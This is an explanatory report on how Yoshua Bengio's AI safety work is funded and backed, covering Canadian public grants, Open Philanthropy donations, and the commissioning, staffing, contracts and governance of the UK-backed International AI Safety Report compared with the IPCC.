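# Government-backed roles for senior academics in AI safety: the International AI Safety Report and the Canadian AI Safety Institute

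## Yoshua Bengio, his funders and what counts as public backing

Since 2023, several governments have given senior university researchers official roles in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse or loss of control. The British government commissions a recurring international review of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report (the Report), and chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024 and pays outside researchers through it. Bengio also founded one of the research institutes that work with CAISI. His career raises the question of how far academic leadership in AI safety depends on the state, and how far on private donors who already hold firm views about AI risk.

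Bengio became known for his work on deep learning, which trains neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the brain) to learn from data rather than follow hand-written rules. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun (Farrow, 2019, *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*). He also founded Mila, the Quebec AI Institute in Montreal. In its profile *Yoshua Bengio*, the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), the federal agency that funds much of Canada's university science, credits him with bringing together more than 1,000 researchers there. He was still Mila's scientific director in late 2024, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio* page now lists him as founder and scientific advisor.

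### Public money before safety money

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a non-profit that brings scientists from different universities into long-running shared programmes. Its supporters include the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec, as well as foundations, companies and individuals. Its first programme, on artificial intelligence and robotics, dates from 1983, according to CIFAR's *40 years*. Hinton joined in 1987, soon after moving to Toronto, and worked on neural networks with money from CIFAR and NSERC when most of the field doubted the idea and funding was intermittent. In 2004, Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to open a programme devoted to neural computation (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). CIFAR has renewed the programme, now called Learning in Machines & Brains, four times, most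 recently in 2025 (CIFAR, *Learning in Machines & Brains*).

Sandusky was writing for CIFAR on the day of Hinton's Nobel Prize, when the institute had good reason to present its early support favourably, and she gives no sums for those years. The order of events is still clear from the dates. According to the biography on his own site, *Main titles and distinctions*, Bengio held a Canada Research Chair, a federally funded professorship, from 2000 to 2019. He took up the chair 17 years before his group received its first large grant for AI safety research.

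The large public sums came after deep learning had proved itself. In September 2016 the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, a federal programme for large university projects, awarded C$93.6 million to IVADO, an alliance of three Montreal institutions. HEC Montréal's *IVADO receives a $93.6 M grant from Canada First* (2016) called it the largest grant the campus had ever received. Bengio was to lead the project, according to Polytechnique Montréal, another member of the alliance. The 2017 federal budget added a national AI strategy, which CIFAR administers. Vector Institute's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto* gives its value as C$125 million. The strategy supports three national AI institutes (Mila, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto) and research posts called Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, one of which Bengio holds. In April 2023 the same fund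 that made the 2016 grant awarded a further C$124.5 million to an AI project led by IVADO, according to Polytechnique Montréal's *Canada First Research Excellence Fund announces major new investment in artificial intelligence* (2023).

Companies also funded Bengio's work. Google (2016) put its total donation to his institute at C$4.5 million over three years. A year later, Facebook committed US$2.625 million over five years to the CIFAR programme and a chair in Montreal, according to Computer Graphics World's *Facebook Announces Major AI Commitment to CIFAR* (2017). Bengio therefore already had both public and corporate funding when he later spoke about risk, and the state was by far the largest contributor.

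When the Government of Canada (2016) announced the IVADO award, it described the aim as giving computers "quasi-human-level performance", a description that does not mention safety. Seven years later, Yoshua Bengio, whom it had funded, began to warn about the prospect of machines that capable.

The grants in Bengio's own name are far smaller. One of them, NSERC's *Discovery Horizons*, is worth C$499,400 over the five years to March 2027, according to the federal register. In 2023 he also won the Herzberg Gold Medal, Canada's highest science prize, which brings up to C$1 million in research funding over five years. In NSERC's *Government of Canada honours exceptional scientists and engineers*, he thanked the federal government and said that Canada's AI ecosystem would not have become what it is without such support. His statement is weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise, because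 he was thanking a funder that had just honoured him, but the record from 1987 onwards points the same way.

### What changed in 2023

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio explains why he came to expect human-level AI sooner. When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more and more impressed. ChatGPT had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. Its successor, GPT-4, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, probably without any new design principle, only more computing power and more or better training. He had also spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. For these reasons, he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent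 confidence.

Two further ideas made the shorter timeline alarming to Bengio. The first, which he took from Hinton, was that digital systems can share exact copies of what they have learned far faster than people can by talking, so a machine that worked on the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass it. The second was that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable, which he became convinced of by reading the safety literature. He signed the spring 2023 open letter that called for more caution with systems stronger than GPT-4. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a TIME profile from later that year, he compares the experience to learning that you have been building a bomb.

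Bengio had come across AI safety well before 2023. He read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book on the danger of losing control of advanced AI, before it was published, and he says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. A commenter under *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a 2017 thread on the forum LessWrong, remembered him as dismissive three years earlier and thought a recent conference had changed his mind. That is hearsay, but the grant discussed there was real. By his own account, he was still content to leave safety to others and work on making neural networks reason until ChatGPT was released. In 2023 he came to see the problem as more urgent and gave more of his working life to it.

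### The safety donors

The 2017 grant came from Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with given resources. Many of the movement's members came to see advanced AI as one of the gravest risks to humanity, and its donors funded much of the early work on AI safety when governments showed little interest. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest of these donors. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

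Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes a grant of US$2.4 million over four years, with US$1.6 million for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal and the rest for two professors at McGill University. Open Philanthropy thought the institute was "already fairly well-funded" and asked Bengio how much more he could use well on safety. He said US$400,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy granted the full amount. Its *Mila AI Safety Research* describes a later grant of US$2 million over two years.

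At the exchange rate in Google's 2016 announcement, the donor's US$2.4 million was about C$3.2 million, or some 3 percent of the IVADO award. But IVADO spread its money across many researchers, few of whom worked on safety. One year of the donor's money, US$400,000 or roughly C$530,000, exceeded what the NSERC grant in Bengio's own name is worth over five years. Private money paid specifically for the safety research at an institution built with public money.

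Open Philanthropy left Bengio free to choose his projects and said it would think the grant worthwhile even if he kept to his original plan, parts of which its advisers had reservations about. But it warned that it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it found unpromising. This is a mild form of control, and public agencies also turn down proposals that their reviewers dislike. Selection is a more serious worry, as Open Philanthropy also noted "significant overlap between his perspective on AI safety and ours". A donor who picks researchers who already share its outlook changes nobody's mind, but the people it funds will publish more and train more students than those it passes over.

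That worry grows with the donor's share of the field. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training at US$168 million in 2024 and US$351 million in 2025, with over US$1 billion expected in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running comparison published by Manifund, a smaller grantmaker, uses a wider definition and puts the 2025 figure at US$409 million, about 70 percent of all the 2025 giving in its table. The share falls to a little over half on the expected figures for 2026, as new donors such as the OpenAI Foundation come in. These figures are estimates with some double counting, and the table leaves out nearly all government money, so they describe only private funding.

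A newer complaint concerns the source of the donors' wealth. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the movement's own forum, describes a loop in which people close to effective altruism joined AI companies, grew rich as the companies did, and now give to organisations that evaluate those same companies. It argues that a donor community can ask whether a project is cost-effective far more easily than it can ask whether its own finances have influenced its idea of cost-effectiveness. Coefficient Giving evidently sees some danger here, since, according to Manifund, it says that by default it gives away any stake it acquires in AI companies to keep its policy grants independent of how those companies perform.

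None of this shows that funding influenced Bengio's warnings. His chair and laboratory did not depend on Open Philanthropy, and he raised the alarm publicly almost six years after its first grant, soon after a technical development that surprised him and that he describes in detail. Whether funders influence an academic's views is harder to settle for those without such public funding, and the question arises again for Bengio with LawZero, the non-profit he launched in June 2025.

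### Bletchley Park and the safety institutes

Governments became seriously involved in AI safety in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries that attended, including Canada and China, signed a declaration that recognised the risks of the most advanced AI and promised to cooperate on them. That same month, Bengio took charge of the first edition of what became the Report, according to the introduction to *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*.

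The summit also popularised the idea of a national AI safety institute, a state body with enough technical staff to examine advanced AI itself instead of relying on what companies report. Britain immediately set one up to test models and fund safety research, and renamed it the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, explains that the federal innovation department leads Canada's institute, CAISI, while the National Research Council carries out research on the government's own priorities and CIFAR runs a programme for outside researchers with C$27 million of federal money. Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute work closely with that programme. CIFAR, which had channelled public money to neural network research since the 1980s, thus began to do the same for safety research.

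### Four kinds of public backing

A state can back a researcher with money, staff, a mandate or standing. Describing all of these as "funded" obscures differences that matter for judging how dependent an academic is and how easily a government could withdraw its support.

Money is the easiest form of public backing to see. Under the NSERC grant, for example, the researcher proposes the project, the agency pays for it, and neither owes the other any advice. The figures still need care, because a commitment is money promised, often up to a ceiling, as with the medal's "up to $1 million", while a disbursement is money actually paid out. According to the register, the agency changed the amount of the NSERC grant in July 2025, three years into the agreement.

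AISI employees work alongside people from Mila in the Report's Secretariat, the team that organises its production. This support is easier to overlook than a grant because grant databases don't list the employees' time as income for Bengio, but a professor who also runs a laboratory could hardly coordinate an international review without such staff.

A mandate here means an official task that comes with access to officials. The Report's Chair has this access through an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments, read drafts and send technical comments. An academic who writes an equally accurate review unasked may not have such readers. A mandate can also influence spending that its holder doesn't control. Brooks wrote that CAISI's research programme would initially use the Report to guide its priorities, so a British appointment affected what Canada would fund.

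Standing is the public recognition that makes others listen. Bengio became an Officer of the Order of Canada in 2017, and the NSERC profile calls him a "moral leader", which is remarkable language for a research council to use about one of its own grantees. But much of his standing doesn't come from any government. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, gave him the Turing Award, and other scientists cite his work. A government that appoints him gains some credibility from that recognition.

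Money, staff, a mandate and honours often arrive separately and end in different ways. Someone who chairs an international panel without pay may have high standing and ministers' attention but receive no government money. The leader of a well-funded laboratory may have no public voice. The IVADO award, for example, put Bengio at the head of a C$93.6 million project but did not ask him to advise anyone on the dangers of AI. A grant ends on a date both sides know in advance, a ministry can move its staff to other work, and a mandate lapses if no government orders another edition of the report. An honour usually lasts for life, so a researcher can lose the money and staff the work requires but keep the titles that make the position look secure.

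## How the International AI Safety Report is commissioned, staffed and paid for

The Report's mandate comes from a short statement that governments agreed at the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November 2023, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). In it, 29 countries and the European Union promised to support an independent report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair the report and promised to set up the Secretariat. Bengio was to summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations and publish before the next summit. No other government promised staff or money in the statement.

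Although the mandate was international, the UK government commissioned the report. In Mila's announcement, Bengio said he was honoured that the UK Government had appointed him. Three months later the British Technology Secretary visited him at Mila, and the UK government released the project's rules the same day. In drafting them, it had drawn on the practice of similar bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for the UN.

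The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules that make the Chair responsible for the Report from start to finish and leave the administration to the Secretariat. The Secretariat's staff handle recruiting the writers, work with governments to form the Expert Advisory Panel, gather the Panel's comments and coordinate the edits that follow. Some of these tasks could influence the text, so it matters who employs the staff. The rules also place the first report under Crown copyright, so the British government owns it, but an open licence lets anyone reuse it.

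### From the interim report to the second edition

The interim version, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* by Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed. A week later AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, called it "Product 3" in an account of its own work that also covered Inspect, its software for testing models. This promotional wording suggests that the institute saw the Report as partly its own, but it is not evidence that officials influenced the content.

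The full version was due by the end of 2024 but came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, credited it to 96 experts. He thanked Britain for its operational support and wrote that it had been important to him that the government agreed to the writers' complete independence. Also on 29 January, the Technology Secretary sent the Report to the chair of the House of Commons committee on science in a letter from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), to which AISI belonged.

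By then the report was already slightly out of date. The writers had stopped writing on 5 December 2024, and a few weeks later OpenAI shared early results from a model called o3, which did far better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio put a note at the front telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

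Shorter reports called Key Updates followed later that year. The Chair's office explained in PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) that the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report. The first Key Update, on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

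The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before a summit in India. Bengio and his team narrowed it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped subjects such as copyright, privacy and the environment. They did this partly to complement the new UN Scientific Panel, which has a broader remit.

### The people behind the 2026 edition

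*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 writers besides Bengio, the Chair. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, France's national institute for computer science. They worked with three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the first edition, and Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead, advised Bengio while he planned the second and stayed on as consultants from July 2025.

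Publicity for the Report tends to give a larger number of authors than the Report itself does. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release from the Chair's office, credits the writing to over 100 independent experts. In the edition itself, Bengio and colleagues describe a writing team of over 30, guided by more than 100 experts, including the government nominees on the Panel. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) gives the impression that governments and international bodies nominated all 96 experts behind the first edition, but they nominated only the 33 members of the Panel. The difference between writers and advisers matters for the budget, because a project like this has to pay its writers but probably not the officials and scientists whom governments send to comment.

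Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to the Panel, 24 Senior Advisers (among them Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu), companies and civil society groups. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which develop the kind of AI the Report assesses. The writers and the Chair decided which comments to use.

The Secretariat for this edition, published in February 2026, had nine people at AISI and five at Mila, compared with eight and two in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025) lists nine at AISI and five at Mila, and *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025) lists eight and five. Although Britain is officially the host, most of the growth has been on the Canadian side, at Mila. Both of Mila's members from January 2025 are still on the February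 2026 list, but only three of AISI's eight are. The lists don't include hours or job titles, so they don't show which institution does more of the work.

### What Britain pays, and to whom

Britain supports the Report through AISI's staff and contracts, most of which have gone to Mila. The first contract was worth £200,000, according to DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). It covered the interim publication and the final report, but DSIT finalised it on 16 August 2024, three months after the interim publication. DSIT gave no reason for the late date. Mila may have paid the early costs and recovered them later, or some contributors may have worked on the interim version without payment from Britain.

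Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal innovation department, also agreed to pay Mila C$33,335 for a research project on general-purpose AI between December 2023 and March 2024, when work on the interim report was under way. The public entry for the contract does not mention the Report, and Mila does plenty of other research on the subject, so the overlap could be a coincidence.

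The second British contract was more than three times as large as the first. In April 2025, DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) announced that Mila would receive £720,000 to help produce the 2025/26 Report. Mila's job was to find, hire and pay the technical specialists who write it, as well as graphic designers, language reviewers, proofreaders and copy editors. DSIT confirmed the award in May. Its award notice, also titled *International Resource* (2025), gives estimated contract dates of 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026. Both Key Updates fell within that period, though DSIT described the contract only as being for the Report.

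£720,000 is a modest sum for a project of this size. If Mila had divided it equally among the 33 writers, each would have received just under £22,000 for about ten months, but some of the money had to go to designers and editors. Most of the writers are attached to universities, think tanks or other research organisations. Many of them probably kept their salaries there, in which case their employers in effect paid for part of the Report. The public records contain no breakdown of who received a fee and how much.

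DSIT awarded both contracts to Mila without competition. For the first, it wrote only that Mila alone could supply the services, for technical reasons. In 2025 it gave a fuller explanation, arguing that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as Chair and that only a contract with his institute would create a direct link between him and them. DSIT also cited Mila's expertise and its large concentration of deep learning researchers.

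An advantage of AISI paying the writers through Mila is that they are not contractors of a government that had promised them independence. But a minister's choice of Chair also decided which institute would get the money, with no rival bid to compare the price against. DSIT recorded that it had carried out a conflicts assessment, as British procurement notices require, but did not include the findings. Nothing in the notices suggests that Bengio gained personally from the contract.

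The case for choosing Mila was also stronger in early 2025 than it is now. DSIT described Bengio as Mila's director and Mila as his organisation. By November 2025, the Chair's office was describing him as a scientific advisor to Mila and scientific director of LawZero. Mila could still win a future contract because of its experience with two editions, but the direct link to Bengio that DSIT emphasised is weaker.

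DSIT hired a separate company, Acolad UK, for translation under a contract worth up to £62,820 (DSIT, 2025). This and the two Mila contracts total about £983,000 across both editions. The Bletchley Park summit cost the department £27.7 million, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The contracts for both editions of the report, the main scientific document to come out of the summit, amount to less than 4 percent of that.

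That total is the sum of money committed, not money spent, and it omits some of the Report's costs. The largest omission on the British side is probably the salaries of AISI's staff. It is also unclear who pays the five Secretariat members at Mila. The £720,000 was for "the individuals required to deliver the report", which could include them, but DSIT's examples were writers, designers and editors. Mila could equally be paying its Secretariat members from its general budget, much of which comes from Canadian public funds.

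### The Chair's terms

Bengio's post is a direct ministerial appointment, which means that a minister chooses the person, usually without an open competition. He first held it for 2024/25, and the Technology Secretary then agreed to extend it by 12 months for the second edition. According to DSIT's April 2025 notice, he determines the Report's final scope, selects the writers and senior advisers, manages the drafting, reviews the text and convenes the Panel. He also leads its promotion to policymakers and the media.

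On paper, all this takes Bengio half a day a week. Ian Murray (2025), a DSIT minister, told Parliament in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology: Public Appointments* that the post was for 26 days a year and ran from 29 January 2025 to 31 March 2026. Bengio may well work more than that, but with so few official days he depends heavily on the Secretariat and the lead writers. For most of the year he is still a professor and runs a research organisation of his own.

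Britain has not disclosed whether it pays Bengio for the 26 days. The parliamentary question asked for the annual pay of everyone with such an appointment, and Murray introduced his list as though it contained the answer, but it gives no pay figures. Their absence doesn't show that Bengio is unpaid, because the list also includes Steve Bates, who chairs the government's Office for Life Sciences full-time and is presumably paid. If Bengio is unpaid, the cost of his time falls on him or on his other employers, including LawZero, which began with private donations.

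### Whether private donors contribute

The acknowledgements in the two full editions list reviewers and people who helped with production, but no philanthropic funders. In his 2025 foreword, Bengio thanks the British government for operational support and no other government. All the funding that can be confidently traced to the Report is therefore British public money.

Private money could still reach the Report indirectly. Mila has received grants for AI safety research from Open Philanthropy, and institutions often use general funds from any source to pay staff who work on several projects. The same applies to the writers' employers, some of which are non-profits. The contributor lists give each person's affiliation but not who paid for their time on the Report. Under the founding rules, contributors' interests should be transparent, and a short statement of who paid each writer would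 help.

The gap matters more for the claim that governments fund the Report than for Bengio's own independence. Governments plainly fund the Report's core, but nobody has published enough to work out their share of the total. A British minister appointed Bengio as Chair, so a donor who covered part of a writer's salary would have no formal hold over him.

### After March 2026

The founding rules required the Secretariat to explore ways of continuing the Report beyond 2024, preferably with a plan ready before the first full edition came out. DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) set out a temporary arrangement in which Britain agreed to keep providing the Secretariat until governments settled on a suitable long-term international home, and Bengio would remain Chair for 2025. There was no deadline for finding that home. Britain's commitment covered only the Secretariat, so writers'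 fees and any Chair after 2025 needed a separate decision.

Britain only partly made that decision for the second edition. Bengio's appointment ends on 31 March 2026, eight weeks after the second edition came out, and Mila's contract is estimated to end the same day. There is no clear public plan for a third edition, or any sign of who would pay for it. An extension may exist without much publicity, since DSIT signed the first Mila contract well after the work had begun. Still, on the timetable of the first two editions, the third would be due in early 2027, and the writers of an annual review would normally be at work many months before publication.

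The arrangement has already survived one change of government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government appointed Bengio, and the Labour government that replaced it in July 2024 signed both contracts with Mila. In July 2026, just after Andy Burnham became prime minister, the government shut down DSIT, as UKTN's *Vallance appointed chair of new PM's AI taskforce* (2026) reported. Kanishka Narayan, who had written the British foreword to the second edition, remained AI minister, so at least one minister knows the Report well. But DSIT had signed the Report's contracts, so another part of government would have to fund any new contract.

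A third edition could come out shortly before an international AI summit, as the interim report and both full editions did. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* notes that summit hosts have been announced through 2028. The third edition might also face more competition for governments' attention, because the UN (2026) expects its own Scientific Panel to produce a first comprehensive report in 2027. If Britain wants its Report to appear alongside the UN's, it will have to renew Bengio's appointment or choose a new Chair, and fund another team of writers. If Britain doesn't do this, another government or an international body would have to, and would also have to take over the Secretariat.

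## Who decides what the International AI Safety Report says

Bengio, as Chair, has the final decision on the Report's scope, writers and content, including the exact wording, under the procedures that DSIT published in February 2024. The governments' nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel only advise him. They should meet at least twice during the work on each report, and he chairs these meetings. Whoever pays for a third edition will also have to decide whether to keep these rules.

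When Panel members disagree about the content, Bengio and the Secretariat try to build consensus, and if that fails, Bengio decides. The members then read a near-final version, and anyone who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Under these rules, a government cannot use its nominee to delete a sentence or hold up publication.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, under the Chair's leadership. That sounds more collegial than the 2024 procedures, which give Bengio the final say when a writer disagrees with him. DSIT wrote those procedures for the first report and meant to review them before any later one. But when it last updated its page on the Panel that advises Bengio, in July 2025, it changed only the list of members, so the 2024 procedures are still the best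 guide to how disputes are settled.

British officials have described the arrangement inconsistently. The UK government wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first full edition. It then wrote that industry leaders had given valuable input, which the writers used where needed, but comments that change a text are a kind of influence. Elsewhere it wrote that the Panel had overseen the work, a bigger role than the procedures allow. Some outsiders overlook the report's independence altogether. Ali called the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report" in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, a news item from a university where several contributors work.

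No government approves the text, but governments' nominees comment on it before publication, and some of them are officials. According to Bengio's list of the Panel, Britain's member in January 2025 was the chief scientific adviser at DSIT, the department that commissioned the Report. There is no public evidence that an official has changed a finding, but readers might not find out if one had, because the procedures don't require anyone to publish the drafts or the Panel's comments. Appointing a different Chair would give a minister more influence over the Report than disputing individual paragraphs.

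The Panel's role is also limited. Bengio (2025) explains in *Second Key Update* that members gave only technical feedback, and that neither they nor the Report endorse any particular policy. This suits governments, because a nominee can correct a passage on cyberattacks without committing a government to do anything about them. Besides advising Bengio, members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, presumably even those they argued against.

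The writers have not always kept strictly to the ban on policy recommendations. In the conclusion to the 2024 interim report, Privitera and colleagues cited the precautionary principle to argue that the world urgently needed to build agreement and devote resources to studying and addressing the risks. This is a mild recommendation to spend money. The procedures rule out all policy recommendations, but both full editions state only that they make no "specific" ones.

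### How governments approve climate reports

Bengio says in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the Report was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Both review existing research for governments, but in very different ways.

At the IPCC, governments first define a report's scope. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that governments and organisations then nominate scientists, and a bureau of experts chooses the authors, weighing geography, gender and discipline as well as expertise. The authors write three drafts. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, co-written by a lead author of an IPCC chapter on health, explains that specialists and the public comment on the drafts and that review editors make sure the authors address every comment. For the AI report, Bengio chooses the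 scope and the authors himself, only selected reviewers see the drafts, and the writers decide which comments to use.

The biggest difference comes at the end, when government delegates go through the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line with the scientists until they agree on it. The delegates "accept" the much longer underlying report as comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line. The scientists attend so that no change to the summary contradicts the research. But according to the IPCC (2024), the authors may edit the chapters afterwards to match the approved summary, so a change that governments win in the summary can also reach the chapters.

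The two bodies handle dissent more similarly. The IPCC's principles allow differing views to be recorded when governments cannot agree on a report. IPCC lead authors must also record scientifically valid views that don't fit the consensus, according to slides published by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists.

*Changing climate change* follows one disputed passage, on the carbon budget, through this process. The carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes a given limit. The idea went from the scientific literature into a chapter of the IPCC's 2013 report, and from there into the draft summary. China, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and other large developing countries opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. One complaint was that a figure focused on carbon dioxide and ignored other greenhouse gases. The scientists who wrote the chapter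 had heard rumours of resistance and prepared for it. Delegates reportedly approved the passage last, and after that none of those governments could easily call it the scientists' private opinion.

Mach, Freeman and colleagues analysed the revisions that governments make and conclude that approval gives scientists and governments joint ownership of the findings, though it generally makes the summaries longer. Other costs are more serious. The United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the message of the summary for the latest synthesis report during its approval, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. *Defogging Climate Change Communication* suggests that repeated review makes the reports hard to read, because authors may avoid clear statements that would attract criticism.

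The IPCC process is also slow. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) puts the whole process at five to seven years, so a review begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would come out between late 2027 and late 2029. Bengio's team produced its interim report in six months.

The AI report gains this speed by giving up some political support. No government has agreed to its wording, so any government can ignore a finding it dislikes without contradicting a text it approved. Line-by-line approval might not work for AI anyway, since the Panel has included nominees from countries that compete fiercely over the technology. Approval also doesn't ensure that politicians absorb the findings. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* reports that British MPs misjudge how soon emissions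 must peak, even though their government approved the summaries.

Pouget and colleagues think no single body can be fast, rigorous and politically binding at once. They recommend a slow UN report that governments help write and a quick one on advanced AI led by independent scientists, much like Bengio's but with more countries involved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which scientists would write the UN's report and a political council could review it and add footnotes. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC but worried about pressure from AI developers. They thought that keeping such a body independent without losing the legitimacy that comes from broad participation was at least as much a political problem as a technical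 one.

Bommasani, one of the Report's writers since the interim version, defends its design and calls the Report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. But he doesn't think it forms a scientific consensus, and he would leave that to a separate process. If he is right, officials who cite the Report as the agreed view of 30 governments, or even of the whole field, are claiming too much for it.

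### An objection from Ireland

The interim report included objections from only one Panel member. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, found its general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the writers had said the future of AI was not fixed, but he thought their language could suggest a bleak outlook whatever anyone did, which might make policymakers take less notice. He also asked for later versions to cover generative AI's effects on education, democracy and the flow of information, as well as regulations that might reduce the risks. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

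Privitera and colleagues printed all this on a page headed "Differing views" and did not answer it there. But another Panel member, Spain's nominee Nuria Oliver, praised the text as comprehensive and balanced in the reactions that the UK government collected for its press release.

Seoighe got some of what he wanted. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), published the day after the first full edition, he said that Irish experts had pressed for human rights and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with the objection in later drafts. He presumably meant the Secretariat, which coordinates edits after the Panel comments. If so, civil servants handled at least some of the changes, though Bengio had the last word. Seoighe also said that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist in Dublin, had joined the core writing group, but the edition lists her as a Senior Adviser, a post with less control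 over the text.

Seoighe seems to have changed his mind about the Report's tone, or at least accepted its remit. He told Silicon Republic that the Report was meant to examine what could go wrong. Bengio's team had meanwhile put a paragraph about the benefits of AI near the front, perhaps partly in answer to complaints like his.

The success on human rights may not have lasted. When Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks, they listed human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as broader concerns that other assessments, including the UN's, would consider. Bengio had consulted widely first, according to his foreword, but the procedures did not require him to get Ireland's agreement. At the IPCC, Ireland would have had a say in approving the scope.

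Neither full edition lists a section for differing views in its table of contents. Panel members may have been satisfied, or they may have found that a private comment to the Secretariat achieved more than a public note.

### Who employs the writers

Bengio controls appointments, and the table shows where the people he chose work. It covers all 33 writers of the 2026 edition and the two people who advised him while he planned it, counting each person once, by the employer printed next to their name. "Public body" means a state research institute or agency, here Inria in France and Britain's Advanced Research + Invention Agency. "Research institute" means Mila, the Alan Turing Institute in London or the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which work closely with universities and combine public and private money. Any other organisation counts as a non-profit or think tank unless it develops general-purpose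 AI models.

| Employer | Lead writers, chapter leads and core writers | Writing group | Chair's advisers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 3 | 11 | 0 | 14 |
| Non-profit or think tank | 2 | 10 | 1 | 13 |
| Research institute | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Public body | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| AI developer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **24** | **2** | **35** |

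Some of the 13 in the second row are hard to classify. Bengio and colleagues don't give each organisation's legal form, and a stricter count might move Apollo Research, Concordia AI or Telic Research to a separate row for companies. The row also includes both general think tanks (Demos and the Carnegie Endowment) and organisations that concentrate on advanced AI (Epoch AI, Forethought and the Centre for the Governance of AI).

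By the same rule, 17 of the 30 people who wrote or led the January 2025 edition worked at universities and nine at non-profits or think tanks. The universities' share fell from 57 to 40 percent in a year, and the non-profits' share rose from 30 to 37 percent. The second edition's narrower scope may explain much of this. It dropped bias, privacy and the environmental effects of AI, which many university researchers study, while specialists in the most extreme risks more often work outside universities.

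The count makes direct control by AI companies or governments look unlikely, since nobody on the list works for a company that builds frontier models and only two people work for a public body. It is much weaker evidence about the influence of private donors. A think tank may rely on government contracts, and a university researcher may hold a donor's grant, as Bengio did from Open Philanthropy, so thirteen cannot be taken as the number of people paid by philanthropy. Affiliations can also change between editions, as when Nicole Wheeler moved from the University of Birmingham to the British state agency.

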